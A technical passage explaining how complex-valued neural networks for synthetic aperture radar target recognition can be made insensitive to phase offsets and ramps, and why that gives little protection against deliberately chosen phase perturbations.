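Some phase changes carry no information about the target. The simplest is a constant offset, which adds the same angle to every pixel's phase. A slight change in the distance between the radar and the scene produces such an offset.

A standard complex-valued network can still respond differently after a phase offset. Its weighted sums rotate with the input, but a common activation function sets negative real and imaginary parts to zero separately. It leaves 1 + i unchanged but returns zero for −1 − i, which is the same value after a half-cycle offset. Singhal and colleagues note that the constant usually added to each weighted sum also breaks the symmetry, because it does not rotate with the input.

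Their network avoids both problems. It omits the constants, uses modified activation functions, and then divides one internal value by another:

exp(iθ)·z₁ / (exp(iθ)·z₂) = z₁/z₂

The offset θ cancels, so nothing after this step can depend on it. In tests on colour photographs encoded as complex numbers, the network's accuracy stayed the same under any offset, while a standard complex network's accuracy varied. Subtracting the average phase before classification worked for simple phase distributions but failed for complicated ones. For radar chips, one could instead subtract the brightest pixel's phase from every pixel, which removes an offset exactly.

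A linear phase ramp shifts the phase of each pixel by a fixed amount relative to the one before it. Two processors can produce images of the same scene that differ by a ramp if they place the centre of the frequency band differently. The ramp leaves the amplitude image unchanged but can greatly change the response of a complex filter. For example, a filter that adds three neighbouring pixels of value 1 gives 3. With a ramp of 90° per pixel, the values become 1, i and −1, and their sum has magnitude 1.

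Multiplying each pixel by the complex conjugate of its neighbour removes a phase offset and turns a phase ramp into a constant phase. Repeating the operation on the products removes that constant phase too. Training on images with random phase offsets and ramps is simpler, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will ignore them.

Being insensitive to phase offsets and ramps gives a classifier almost no protection against a Phase Attack. An offset accounts for one of the 16,384 degrees of freedom in a chip's phases, and ramps in two directions account for two more, so the attacker can still use the other 16,381.

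Some harmless phase changes are neither offsets nor ramps. Parking a vehicle 4 millimetres further from the radar shifts the phase of its pixels by about a quarter of a cycle relative to the grass. The amplitudes change only in pixels that contain both vehicle and ground. A classifier that relies on this phase difference is therefore relying on millimetre differences in where the vehicle happened to be parked.

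### Accidental and deliberate phase changes

A classifier that fails under a constant phase offset is unreliable even without an attack, because the distance to the scene varies by far more than a wavelength from flight to flight. Testing with random offsets should reveal this fault. If a classifier fails only under thousands of carefully chosen phase rotations, it may still work well in ordinary use, and finding the fault requires an optimiser.

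A network that resists small attacks can still have the first fault. A half-cycle phase offset moves a pixel of amplitude 0.8 by 1.6, which is 160 times a perturbation budget of 0.01. The network could therefore withstand every perturbation within that budget and still change its classification when the aircraft flies a few millimetres further away.

Some evidence suggests that training against attacks also helps with natural errors. In *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) tested adversarial training on SAR images with noise and phase errors in the signal. In some cases, it recovered 40% in accuracy that would otherwise have been lost to sinusoidal or wideband phase noise. More complex networks benefited more. But random phase noise is not a worst case, so the result does not show how the networks would handle phase errors chosen by an attacker.

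Griffith's correction has a similar limit. It removes errors that affect the whole scene in the same way, including many caused by faults in the aircraft and the radar, but it cannot remove phase rotations that someone applies separately to each pixel after focusing.
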